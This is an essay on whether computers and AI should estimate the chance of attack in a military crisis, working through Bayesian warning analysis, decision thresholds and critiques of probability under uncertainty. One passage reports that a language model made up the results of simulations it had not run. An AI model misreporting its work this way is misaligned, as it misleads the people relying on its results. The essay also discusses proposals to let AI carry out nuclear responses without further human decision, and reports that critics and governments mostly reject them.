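# Should a Computer Be Trusted to Weigh the Evidence in a Military Crisis?

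## The question, the warning scenario and the basic terms

Warning intelligence tries to tell a government that another state may be about to attack, early enough for the government to act. It became a separate specialty in the United States in the late 1940s. Grabo, who did this work for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, recounts in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) how the Soviet blockade of Berlin and other scares of those years led analysts to list the things a country does before it goes to war and watch for them. Analysts began using computers early on, which raised the question of whether a machine should weigh the evidence when a leader faces many uncertain signs and has little time. Capable AI has made that question more pressing. Some say yes, because a machine can combine more signs than a person can, faster and without fear or anger. Others reply that a crisis is too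 fluid and too charged for formal probability, and that too much depends on what the adversary chooses to do next.

Suppose an aide wakes a head of government in the middle of the night. A rival state has moved troops to the border, called up its reserves, gone silent on military radio and recalled its diplomats. One adviser thinks an attack is coming, and another thinks the rival is bluffing to win a concession. They have eight hours to decide how to respond. A computer program that has processed every available report estimates a 29% chance of an attack within 30 days (the next section works through the calculation). How much weight should the leader give that number?

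The scenario resembles the real crises Grabo describes. Reports arrive faster than anyone can check them, and analysts work from memory because they have no time to go back through their files. Some people think an attack quite likely and others quite unlikely, partly because they have seen different amounts of the evidence. The most senior people have usually seen the least of it, and they rely more on what they already believed. A large mobilisation in response may deter an attack, or it may provoke a first strike that the rival would not otherwise have launched.

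### The case for trusting the number

The argument that the machine would do the job better combines five claims, though people tend to present it as one.

1. Using more variables improves the judgement. The list that US warning analysts used during part of the Cold War had 123 entries, and nobody can hold 123 things in mind at once. Three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, add that people judge likelihood by whatever comes easily to memory, and that most cannot correctly combine even two conditional probabilities.
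2. Speed matters. In the nuclear case, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, put the time a president may have to decide at six minutes at most.
3. Machines lack the emotions that distort human judgement. Lowther and McGiffin write that AI can assess the pros and cons of different actions "in a thoroughly unemotional manner".
4. The situation can be expressed in probabilities. DeWees and colleagues compare probability to long division and call it "an arena best left to machines". Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, disagrees. Just war theorists ask whether a resort to war has a reasonable prospect of success, and a more recent principle has them ask how likely force is to bring escalation, meaning a move to a more dangerous level of conflict. Both questions look made for a machine that deals in probabilities,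 and Renic argues that this optimism is a mistake.
5. People can use the output well. The leader has to understand what 29% means, and then neither obey it blindly nor wave it away.

Each of these could be false while the other four are true, so I test each one separately below. The case also depends on some more than others. If speed turns out not to matter much, the case is weaker but still holds. If the situation cannot be expressed in probabilities, there is no number to trust. And if people misuse the program's output, its accuracy does not help the leader.

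### Strategic and tactical warning

How much speed matters depends on the kind of warning. Strategic warning comes before an attack begins and draws on indicators and on estimates of what the adversary intends. An indicator is an observable event, such as a call-up of reserves, that bears on whether an attack is coming. Tactical warning comes from sensors once an attack is under way. Ramsey and Boerner draw a similar distinction in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, a formerly secret CIA article from the Cold War. They write that tactical warning relies only on detection devices and leaves a few hours at best, while strategic warning needs a great deal of other material that is harder to quantify.

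Lowther and McGiffin worry about a six-minute window during tactical warning, when the missile is already in the air. The leader in the scenario has strategic warning and eight hours, so a program that answers in two seconds instead of ten minutes would help that leader very little. Its coverage of the files might help more. Grabo holds that the best warnings usually come from a long review of information gathered over weeks or months, which people on duty in a crisis have no time to do.

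Strategic warning is also harder because the rival's government may not yet have decided whether to attack, and its decision may depend partly on what the leader does tonight. Better instruments can establish whether a missile has been launched, but they can't detect a decision that hasn't been made.

### Three kinds of machine

"The machine" can mean very different things, and a good record for one kind says little about another.

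With a fixed formula, people decide in advance how much each indicator should count, and the computer does the arithmetic. Ramsey and Boerner describe an early step towards such a formula. They took 28 of the 123 indicators, including cancelled leave, tighter military security, new codes and shrinking diplomatic missions in Western countries. Five people who knew the warning problem scored each indicator from −2 to +2 for how far it supported each of seven explanations, which ranged from premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. An IBM 709 computer then analysed the average scores for eight of the indicators to see whether the explanations had different patterns of scores. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from a limited war each had a distinct pattern, but the patterns for limited war and guerrilla war were nearly the same.

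The experiment did not produce a probability of attack, and all of the computer's information came from the five judges. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged that the judges had scored each indicator by itself, with no stated background of international relations, although analysts rarely read an indicator that way in practice.

A sensor-based warning system detects the physical traces of an attack. The American system uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch, then checks the finding against long-range radar, so two independent instruments must both show an attack. On the night of the scenario, it would detect nothing because nobody has fired anything.

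A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and answers and reasons in words. It can take in cables, intercepted messages and newspapers without anyone first turning them into scores, and it can give reasons for its estimate. Such models are already in military use. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, note that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements that opened their models to US defence work. But the models are hard to check. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that when a system describes the present, users can base their trust on the quality of its data and its tested performance. These help least when the system produces a plan or a prediction. An officer can send someone to see whether an object is a tank, but nobody can check in that way whether an attack will come within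 30 days.

The program in the scenario could be a formula or a language model.

### What 29% means

Neither an attack nor 30 days without one would show that the program was wrong, since it put the chance of no attack at 71%. A single case can rarely show whether such a forecast was right, so the usual remedy is to look at many forecasts together. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who predicts a 70% chance of victory and loses. The general may have misjudged or may have been unlucky. But across all the battles to which generals gave a 70% chance of victory, they should have won about 70%.

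Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the program is well calibrated, an attack should follow in about 29 of every 100 situations where it puts the chance of attack at 29%.

Human advisers do not set a high standard for a computer to meet. Friedman collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials called 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer. They were giving quick survey answers, not finished intelligence assessments that colleagues would review, so the results reflect intuition. But much of the advice a leader gets when a crisis leaves little time is also intuition.

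The leader needs a program that is calibrated and that also gives clearly higher numbers before real attacks than before false alarms. If one crisis in twenty ended in an attack, a program that answered 5% every time would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because its answer would be the same in both cases.

Even a good estimate isn't enough to decide what to do, because whether 29% is high or low depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Grabo thinks that if the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor had been judged to be even 10% in early December 1941, the US fleet would probably have been dispersed.

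### Prediction and judgement

The best-known argument for keeping people in charge centres on that gap between the number and the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. By prediction they mean using available information to fill in missing information, whether about the future or the present. By judgement they mean setting the payoffs, such as how bad it would be to be caught unprepared compared with starting a war over a false alarm. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and they argue that this makes judgement more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. In these terms, the 29% is a prediction and contains no judgement.

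Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. If goals are clear but data are poor, automation becomes risky, and a weapon may fire on the wrong target. People and machines need to work together when data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, as is often the case in intelligence and planning. People have the advantage where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, as in strategy and command. In their longer article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they warn that war may provide neither the good data nor the clear judgement that machine prediction needs.

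The scenario does not fit neatly into any of these categories. There are many reports tonight, but a program would have to learn what they mean from past crises with this rival that ended in war, and there have been few or none.

DeWees and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Machines would list the options, the possible results and their probabilities, and people would say how much each result is worth. In their example, a commander values destroying an enemy aircraft carrier at 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet at −500. Sinking one carrier without losing a jet and sinking two carriers while losing two jets both total 1,000 points, so a commander who prefers one outcome to the other has assigned the wrong values.

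The two camps disagree about whether a commander can write the numbers down beforehand. DeWees and colleagues think a commander can, and would let systems act on those numbers at machine speed when necessary. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works only where someone can define the conditions for each action precisely in advance. In a complicated or unusual situation, they think each new prediction needs a new judgement.

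### Decision support and delegation

The scenario is a case of decision support, in which a machine supplies assessments or options and a person decides. Under delegation, the machine's output triggers the action and nobody makes a further decision.

Lowther and McGiffin make the best-known case for going further. They fear that new missiles will leave a US president too little time to respond to a nuclear attack. They suggest that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system detect the attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They admit that AI is "no panacea" and has had many failures.

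Their sequel five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, rejects any use of general AI in this role, but it shows how little may separate decision support from delegating the decision. In manual mode, the proposed system would show the president the option closest to the one chosen in peacetime, and in automatic mode it would carry that option out. The same software does both, and the president could switch modes during a crisis.

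The original proposal drew mostly criticism, as Lowther (2019) acknowledged within weeks in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. A reply in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had published the proposal, called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster". Governments have so far sided with the critics, at least in public. Erskine and Miller list their pledges, including a joint one by France, Britain and the United States in 2022 and an understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

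James Johnson, a scholar of AI and strategy, objects even to using AI for decision support. The title of his paper *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) refers to the American military theorist John Boyd's description of command as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson argues that machines cannot do the orienting, because there is hardly any data on events such as nuclear war, each crisis is new, and an adversary changes the rules in order to win. He counts emotion and experience among the things that help people cope with such situations, which reverses the third premise. However, in an essay for the European Leadership Network, he says it is too simple to oppose autonomous weapons just because machines lack human emotions.

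Much of this is theory, and some of it applies to people as well. The advisers have as few past nuclear wars to learn from as the program does, and Johnson grants that intuition has its own biases. He raises a more troubling problem with the boundary that Goldfarb and Lindsay draw. People who are stressed and short of time tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, a habit called automation bias. A machine that sorts and summarises the reports also determines what its user never sees. Johnson asks how much more human such a decision is than one a machine makes alone. The leader in the scenario keeps the formal power to decide, but may spend the eight hours looking at one number and the program's summary.

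## How a machine turns warning signs into a probability and a decision

The program's 29% comes from Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for changing an estimate when new evidence arrives. The CIA was trying the rule on warning problems by 1967. One of its analysts, Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gave his colleagues the version that is easiest to use:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

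Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't, so a probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before the latest evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if an attack is coming than if it isn't. Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

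Evidence can sound alarming and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how a CIA office used Bayes' theorem in the mid-1970s to follow the risk of war in the Middle East. In its worked example, an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says on the radio that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning the offensive and 80% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.24:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 12%.

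Many weak signs can add up to a strong conclusion. Zlotnick's earlier article *A Theorem for Prediction* illustrates this with two boxes of poker chips. One box is 60% red and 40% blue, and the other is the reverse. A gambler draws chips from one box without knowing which it is, putting each chip back before drawing again. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red box by 3/2, and each blue chip multiplies them by 2/3. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds are about 5 to 1. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are about 130 to 1, even though the draws are close to an even split.

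Analysts normally read all the evidence and then estimate how likely war is. With Bayes' theorem, they judge one piece of evidence at a time and use the formula to combine those judgments into a probability. Zlotnick thought this would suit people because psychologists had found them better at judging single items than at combining many.

### The scenario worked through

The numbers in the scenario are illustrative. Suppose the rival attacks in one 30-day period out of 1,000, or about once in 82 years. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. The program multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio for each of the four signs.

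| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new sign | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Troops at the border | 2 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| Reserves called up | 5 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
| Radio silence | 4 | 40 to 999 | 3.8% |
| Diplomats recalled | 10 | 400 to 999 | 28.6% |

The order in which the signs arrive doesn't change the final probability, but it can mislead someone watching the estimate change. Here the recall of diplomats seems to account for almost the whole rise because it moved the estimate from 4% to 29%. If that report had arrived first, it would have moved the estimate only from 0.1% to 1%.

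The table also treats every report as true. For reports that a source may have made up, Zlotnick proposed raising the likelihood ratio to the power of a reliability rating between 0 and 1. If the leader's intelligence service rates the report about the diplomats 0.5, the report's ratio falls from 10 to about 3.2, and the final estimate falls from 29% to 11%. Zlotnick warns that the rating must reflect the source's record and not the content of the report. An analyst who thinks an attack is absurd will tend to distrust anyone who reports signs of one, so a rating based on content would let the analyst's existing belief affect how much the evidence counts.

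### When several signs have one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent both among cases where an attack is coming and among cases where none is. Within each group, seeing one sign must not change how likely the others are.

Suppose the rival is holding a large exercise to rehearse for war, and as part of it calls up reserves, stops using military radio and brings its diplomats home. The program has counted three signs, but they all come from the decision to hold the exercise. If together they multiply the odds by 10, instead of 5 × 4 × 10 = 200, the four signs multiply the odds by 20 instead of 400. The odds of attack are then 20 to 999, and the probability is 2%.

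Suppose that, in 30-day periods that don't end in an attack, the rival calls up reserves 10% of the time, goes silent on the radio 20% of the time and recalls diplomats 5% of the time. If these events were unrelated, all three would coincide in only 0.1% of those periods. But if the rival holds an exercise involving all three in 2% of the periods, they will coincide at least 2% of the time. If that figure is exactly 2%, and all three come before 20% of real attacks, the correct joint ratio is 20% ÷ 2% = 10. The program got 200 because it divided by 0.1% instead.

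So the same four reports, with the same ratio for each report by itself, can give a probability of 29% or 2%. The arithmetic is right in both cases. An adviser who knows that the rival holds this exercise every autumn could correct the estimate more than any amount of extra computing would.

A similar problem arises if the rival is bluffing to win a concession, as one adviser thinks. "No attack" covers both a rival doing nothing unusual and one applying every kind of pressure short of war. Zlotnick points out that after weeks of threats and military alerts, only the second is still believable. A bluffer is then almost as likely as an invader to move troops to the border, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He thinks this is why evidence near the climax of a crisis often seems ambiguous at the time and obvious in hindsight. A program with a fixed ratio of 2 for troop movements would still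 double the odds of an attack.

Analysts can reduce overcounting in several ways, each with a drawback. When the CIA replayed the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis, Zlotnick counted events rather than reports, and treated successive photographs of the same missile site as one item. That left few items, so the starting odds strongly influenced the result. Schweitzer asked his analysts to rate only one item from any group they thought overlapped, which works if they notice the overlap.

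Another way is to put the common cause into the model, though someone has to think of that cause beforehand. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) does this for the ten days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, when the US Navy picked up no radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers. The carriers might have been hiding, or the Navy's two listening stations might not have been working. In the model, the stations had a 70% and a 90% chance of being reliable, and if both had failed, silence was not evidence either way.

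The crudest remedy is to pull all the ratios toward 1. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this with a language model that searched the web to answer questions about future events. For each batch of search results, a model rated how typical the results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a formula turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio. Because plain multiplication overcounts related results, Murphy raised each ratio to a power below 1. The best version used 0.35. On 80 questions, that version scored 65.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The starting estimates alone scored 63.1. But the language model scored 70.4 when it revised its own estimate as it read, without any formula. Murphy also chose the power on the same 80 questions, which would tend to inflate the formula's score.

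A formal calculation therefore won't necessarily beat an informal one. If the ratios are poor, the right rule for combining them may not help much. The size of the correction also matters. In the scenario, applying the power of 0.35 would reduce the combined ratio from 400 to about 8, and the probability from 29% to less than 1%. That power suited web searches, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit army movements.

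### From a probability to a decision

A simple formula can take account of how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability of an attack. Let B be the benefit of acting before a real attack, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm, both compared with waiting. The leader gains B with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p, so acting has a better expected result than waiting when pB is greater than (1 − p)F. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

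p > F ÷ (F + B)

For an alert that puts forces on a higher state of readiness, illustrative values of F = 1 and B = 4 give a threshold of 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The alert is justified at an estimate of 29% but not at 2%.

The leader might instead strike first, to forestall the attack that the signs seem to predict. Striking on a false alarm would start a war that nobody else was planning, so we set F at 100 and leave B at 4. The threshold is then 100 ÷ 104, or 96%. Evidence that justifies an alert could therefore fall far short of justifying a strike.

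Ellsberg (1960) framed nuclear war this way, as a choice between striking and waiting, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. For each side, there is some probability of an enemy strike at which the two options are equally good. The simple formula leaves out how an alert or a strike may affect the rival's decision.

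Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. The leader has eight hours and can also run a test, by finding out whether the rival is holding an exercise. The answer could lower the estimate from 29% to 2%, below the 20% threshold for an alert, so it is worth some delay. A report that could only raise the estimate from 29% to 35% would not be worth a delay for this decision, because the estimate would stay above the threshold.

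When an alert does little harm and a missed attack is disastrous, the probability needed to justify an alert can be extremely low. Blum and Paté-Cornell assign a loss of 1 to a surprise attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and 0.00001 to an alert there. If the alert would avert the whole loss, it is worth raising at any probability above 1 in 100,000. Their full model also accounts for the two days the fleet would need to respond and the advantage of delaying losses. The model produced an alert for Oahu on December 2, 1941, five days before the attack.

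The model had not predicted the attack. At the start, it gave Oahu a 9.5% chance of being the carriers' target and Manila Bay in the Philippines 85.5%. Even on December 6, it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at 2.5%. The alert resulted from the costs used in the model, and Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of what US commanders in 1941 thought those costs were. They say their figures are justified "only by the authors' sense of history". They also chose the figures knowing what had happened, so the example is better evidence of how the method works than of how well it would have done at the time.

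### Rare attacks and false alarms

The same arithmetic explains why nearly all the alarms from an excellent sensor can be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, we would expect about one attack, which the sensor would probably detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of the alarms would be real.

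After the alarm, the probability that an attack is under way is only about 1%. The alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 990, but the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. It is easy to confuse this probability with the 99% detection rate, which is the chance of an alarm if an attack is under way.

Making the sensor less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real attacks. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, notes that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. On a given budget, stricter criteria against one error usually allow more of the other. Suppose new settings cut false alarms to one day in 10,000 but missed one attack in ten instead of one in a hundred. An alarm would then have about an 8% chance of being real.

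A second sensor is a better remedy if it is independent of the first. If two sensors with the original error rates both give an alarm, the chance of an attack rises to about 91%, still below the illustrative 96% threshold for a first strike. But if one false alarm in ten comes from a fault that affects both sensors, such as an error in a shared computer, the chance falls to about 9%, and agreement between the sensors loses most of its value, as it did in the exercise.

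The probability of an attack after an alarm also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. A 29% chance of attack over 30 days is roughly 1% a day. An alarm tonight from one of the original sensors would raise that daily figure to about 91%, assuming the crisis had not made false alarms more common. But if the exercise explained three of the four signs and the true 30-day figure was 2%, the same alarm would raise the probability to only about 40%. An error in strategic warning can therefore cause an error in tactical warning, even when the sensor works as designed.

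The error rates are uncertain as well. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck point out in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* that there may be so little evidence for estimating these probabilities that the figures are "fuzzy". Engineers can count a sensor's false alarms, but they can't check a 99% detection rate against real attacks because there have been no nuclear missile attacks on the United States. That rate would have to come from tests and calculations.

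### What the machine computes and what someone must supply

Current AI can do the arithmetic. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models on puzzles about eight invented classes of protein. The models received the starting probabilities, the exact rules linking each class to experimental results, and then the results. Their answers were far off when they had to respond immediately, but nearly exact when they could reason first. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, made up the results of simulations it hadn't run, but it came close to the correct answers once it could run code. An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), found that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely.

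When Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events in separate conversations, the probabilities still often contradicted one another, though the stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. In a crisis, two aides who consult the same model separately could therefore bring the leader estimates that cannot both be right.

In the protein puzzles, however, the researchers supplied everything except the calculation. In a crisis, someone must choose the hypotheses, the prior probability, the likelihood ratios and the values of F and B. A language model can suggest all of these, but its suggestions are judgements, like an analyst's, and they can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

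Schweitzer's group used four hypotheses: no major hostilities, an attack by Syria, an attack by Israel, and an Egyptian decision to disavow its disengagement agreement with Israel. For the calculation, they assumed that exactly one of these was true, though they knew the list was incomplete and that some of them might overlap. If a rival plans something that is not on the list, such as seizing one small island, the program will divide all the probability among the wrong explanations. No likelihood ratio can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

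The hypotheses also change over time. "An attack within 30 days" will cover a different period tomorrow, and a rival's promise of restraint from last month may no longer reflect its policy. Schweitzer's office therefore dropped old evidence and recalculated from the analysts' original estimates, which it updated from time to time.

The choice of prior can matter as much as all the evidence. The scenario's figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes the crisis began in an ordinary month. Someone could reasonably start from months in which the rival had already made threats, and get a much higher figure, but the program must not then count those threats again as new evidence. Hellman argues that estimates of the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail can be useful even if they are accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Such estimates may be enough to judge whether a policy is dangerously risky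 over many years, but they are not always accurate enough for a decision tonight.

The values have a similar influence on the decision. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model needed about 14,000 inputs, most of which a computer filled in from rules they had chosen. Only twelve inputs were costs, but the alert for Oahu depended heavily on them. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that their method processes information consistently but cannot show whether the inputs are correct.

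Zlotnick's advice was to run the calculation several times with different figures and see whether the conclusion changes. For the scenario, that gives these probabilities of attack:

| Prior probability | All four signs independent | Three signs from one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 17% |

Only two of the six results are above the 20% threshold for an alert, and none comes near the 96% threshold for a first strike. The case for an alert depends on assumptions, which the leader's advisers should spend their eight hours checking.

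## Whether a fast-moving crisis can be given probabilities

The same four signs gave probabilities of attack from 0.2% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. One could try to work out which assumptions are right, or conclude that no such probability exists and that 29% is a guess that looks like a measurement. Economists have defended the second view for a century, and analysts who tried to apply probability to real crises found practical problems that seem to support it.

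### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

The American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

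The leader's crisis looks like uncertainty in this sense, because nobody has records of a thousand similar crises with this rival. The prior of 1 in 1,000 came from counting 30-day periods, most of which had little in common with the current one.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. He wrote of matters like the last two, "We simply do not know."

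Keynes conceded, however, that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. Knight conceded that being able to measure the uncertainty makes no difference to how someone acts when they face only a single case. So neither offers the leader a different way to decide. But they do show that the 29% is an opinion, not a figure based on a record of similar cases.

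Opinions about the chance of war can still be informative. In the same year as Keynes's article, Frank Klingberg asked 220 people who knew about world affairs to rate the chance of war within ten years between 88 pairs of states. Schweitzer cites a later finding that the ratings correlated highly with which side each state took in the Second World War and the order in which states entered it. The raters judged well which wars were more likely, but this doesn't show that a rating of 70 meant a 70% chance.

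The statistician Leonard Savage's book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the best-known argument that a rational person's choices imply probabilities, but he meant it only for what he called small worlds. These are simplified problems, such as a card game, in which a person can list the possible situations and the result of each action in each one. A crisis may not be a small world, because the rival can do something nobody listed. Schweitzer recalls the warning of the elder Moltke, the Prussian general, that an enemy always seems to have three options and usually takes the fourth.

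An analyst can reserve some probability for "something else". But to apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst must also estimate how likely the latest evidence would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can do that without saying what "something else" is. I don't think any formula solves this problem. Advisers who discuss only an attack or a bluff face the same problem, whether or not they use numbers.

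### Do choices already imply odds?

The usual defence of numbers is that leaders can't avoid them. Zlotnick pointed out that people put numbers on their beliefs whenever they offer or accept a bet. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, describe how to find the number. Suppose you can win a prize either by betting correctly that a certain foreign leader will lose power by the end of the year, or by drawing a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader has at most a 30% chance of losing power. Changing the mix of marbles until you have no preference would reveal your estimate.

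By the same reasoning, and with the illustrative figures used earlier, the alert is worth ordering if the chance of an attack is above 20%. A leader who accepts those figures and orders no alert is acting as if the chance were lower. Refusing to state a number only makes that judgement harder for others to challenge.

Friedman develops this defence in his book *War and Chance*. The chapter *Subjective Probability and International Politics* accepts that nearly all important estimates in international politics are subjective. Friedman argues that no foreign policy analyst could accept the consequences of calling them meaningless for that reason, even though the position is consistent. An adviser who held it would, for instance, have no grounds for thinking an attack by this rival more likely than an attack by a close ally. He also argues that any insight the estimates contain can always be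 expressed as a percentage.

Using words instead of numbers can hide disagreement. In *Words of estimative probability*, Collins retells how a CIA document from March 1951 called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that published it, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked members of the board responsible for such estimates, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

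The betting argument has a weakness, however, which Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), exposed with another urn. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you can choose between bets that pay as follows:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
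| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B, because they know that 30 balls are red and there might be no black ones. Most also prefer D to C, because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring D to C implies that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow". Since yellow is in both, the second preference implies that black is more likely than red.

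Many people, including Savage, whose own principles forbid these preferences, kept them after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict. Ellsberg concluded that people respond to ambiguity as well as to likelihood. Ambiguity depends on how much information they have, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. One of his examples of an ambiguous matter, "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent", describes the leader's problem well.

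Friedman and Zeckhauser think this response to ambiguity is a mistake. They argue that a cautious person should give more weight to bad outcomes and leave the probabilities alone. Otherwise caution would make an analyst lower the estimated chance that a hidden terrorist has been found, but raise the estimated chance that an attack is coming. The rule is convincing for advisers, since a leader can't use an estimate that someone has secretly adjusted. But it doesn't show that a leader is wrong to prefer an action whose results depend less on a shaky estimate. Ellsberg left that question open, though he kept the forbidden preferences himself.

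### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, US officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In one way this was easier than predicting an attack, because the answer did not depend on a decision he had yet to make.

The estimates still differed widely. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, the head of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people said about 80%, and some said 40% or 30%. President Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He told the meeting that it was "a flip of the coin", then approved the raid in which US forces found and killed bin Laden.

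People disagree about what the remark meant. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an extract from a book by the economists Kay and Mervyn King, says Obama was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not stating a probability of 0.5. Kay and King call this kind of situation radical uncertainty, and they think putting numbers on it gives a false impression of knowledge.

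Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama settled on odds of about 50/50 and lost information by doing so. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally believable, the sensible estimate is their average, 69%. The 40% estimate deserved less weight because it came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. They add that people tend to fall back on 50/50 when a question is complicated, whatever the evidence.

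Obama's later comments sound more like Kay's reading, but they don't settle the matter. In a clip broadcast by the Utah public radio station KUER (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation" and explained that they could not say definitively that bin Laden was there. The difference between 50% and 69% could still have mattered. Both figures led to the same decision if the raid was worth trying at any probability above 40%, but a president who believed the chance was 50% would have called it off if the threshold was 60%.

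Averaging made sense because the advisers had seen the same evidence. Morell said they differed because of their past experience, and his included the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. When advisers have seen different evidence, averaging can give a badly wrong estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one state will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should estimate more than 40%. If the two facts are independent in the sense Bayes' theorem requires, the estimate should be about 84%.

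A leader whose advisers disagree should therefore first ask whether they have read the same reports.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given President Obama one estimate and, separately, told him how far new information might move it. Knowing that would have helped him decide whether to act or wait for more intelligence. The leader in the exercise faces the same choice while the question is unresolved.

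### What analysts found when they tried it

Zlotnick favoured Bayes' theorem, but in a 1970 conference paper he described four problems that had come up in the CIA's tests.

The first problem was that evidence becomes less reliable with age. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but even an analyst who believed them could not assume it would stay that way. Schweitzer's office dropped old evidence, but an analyst can instead decide in advance how quickly each piece should lose weight.

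Oren (2021) recounts in *No Man in the Machine* that Israeli leaders debated the chance of an Egyptian attack about five months before the 1973 war. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, correctly predicted that President Sadat would find an excuse not to fight. In October the reports were similar and Zeira predicted the same thing, but Sadat had decided to attack. A program that had learned from the false alarm in the spring might have given the same signs less weight in October, when an attack was coming.

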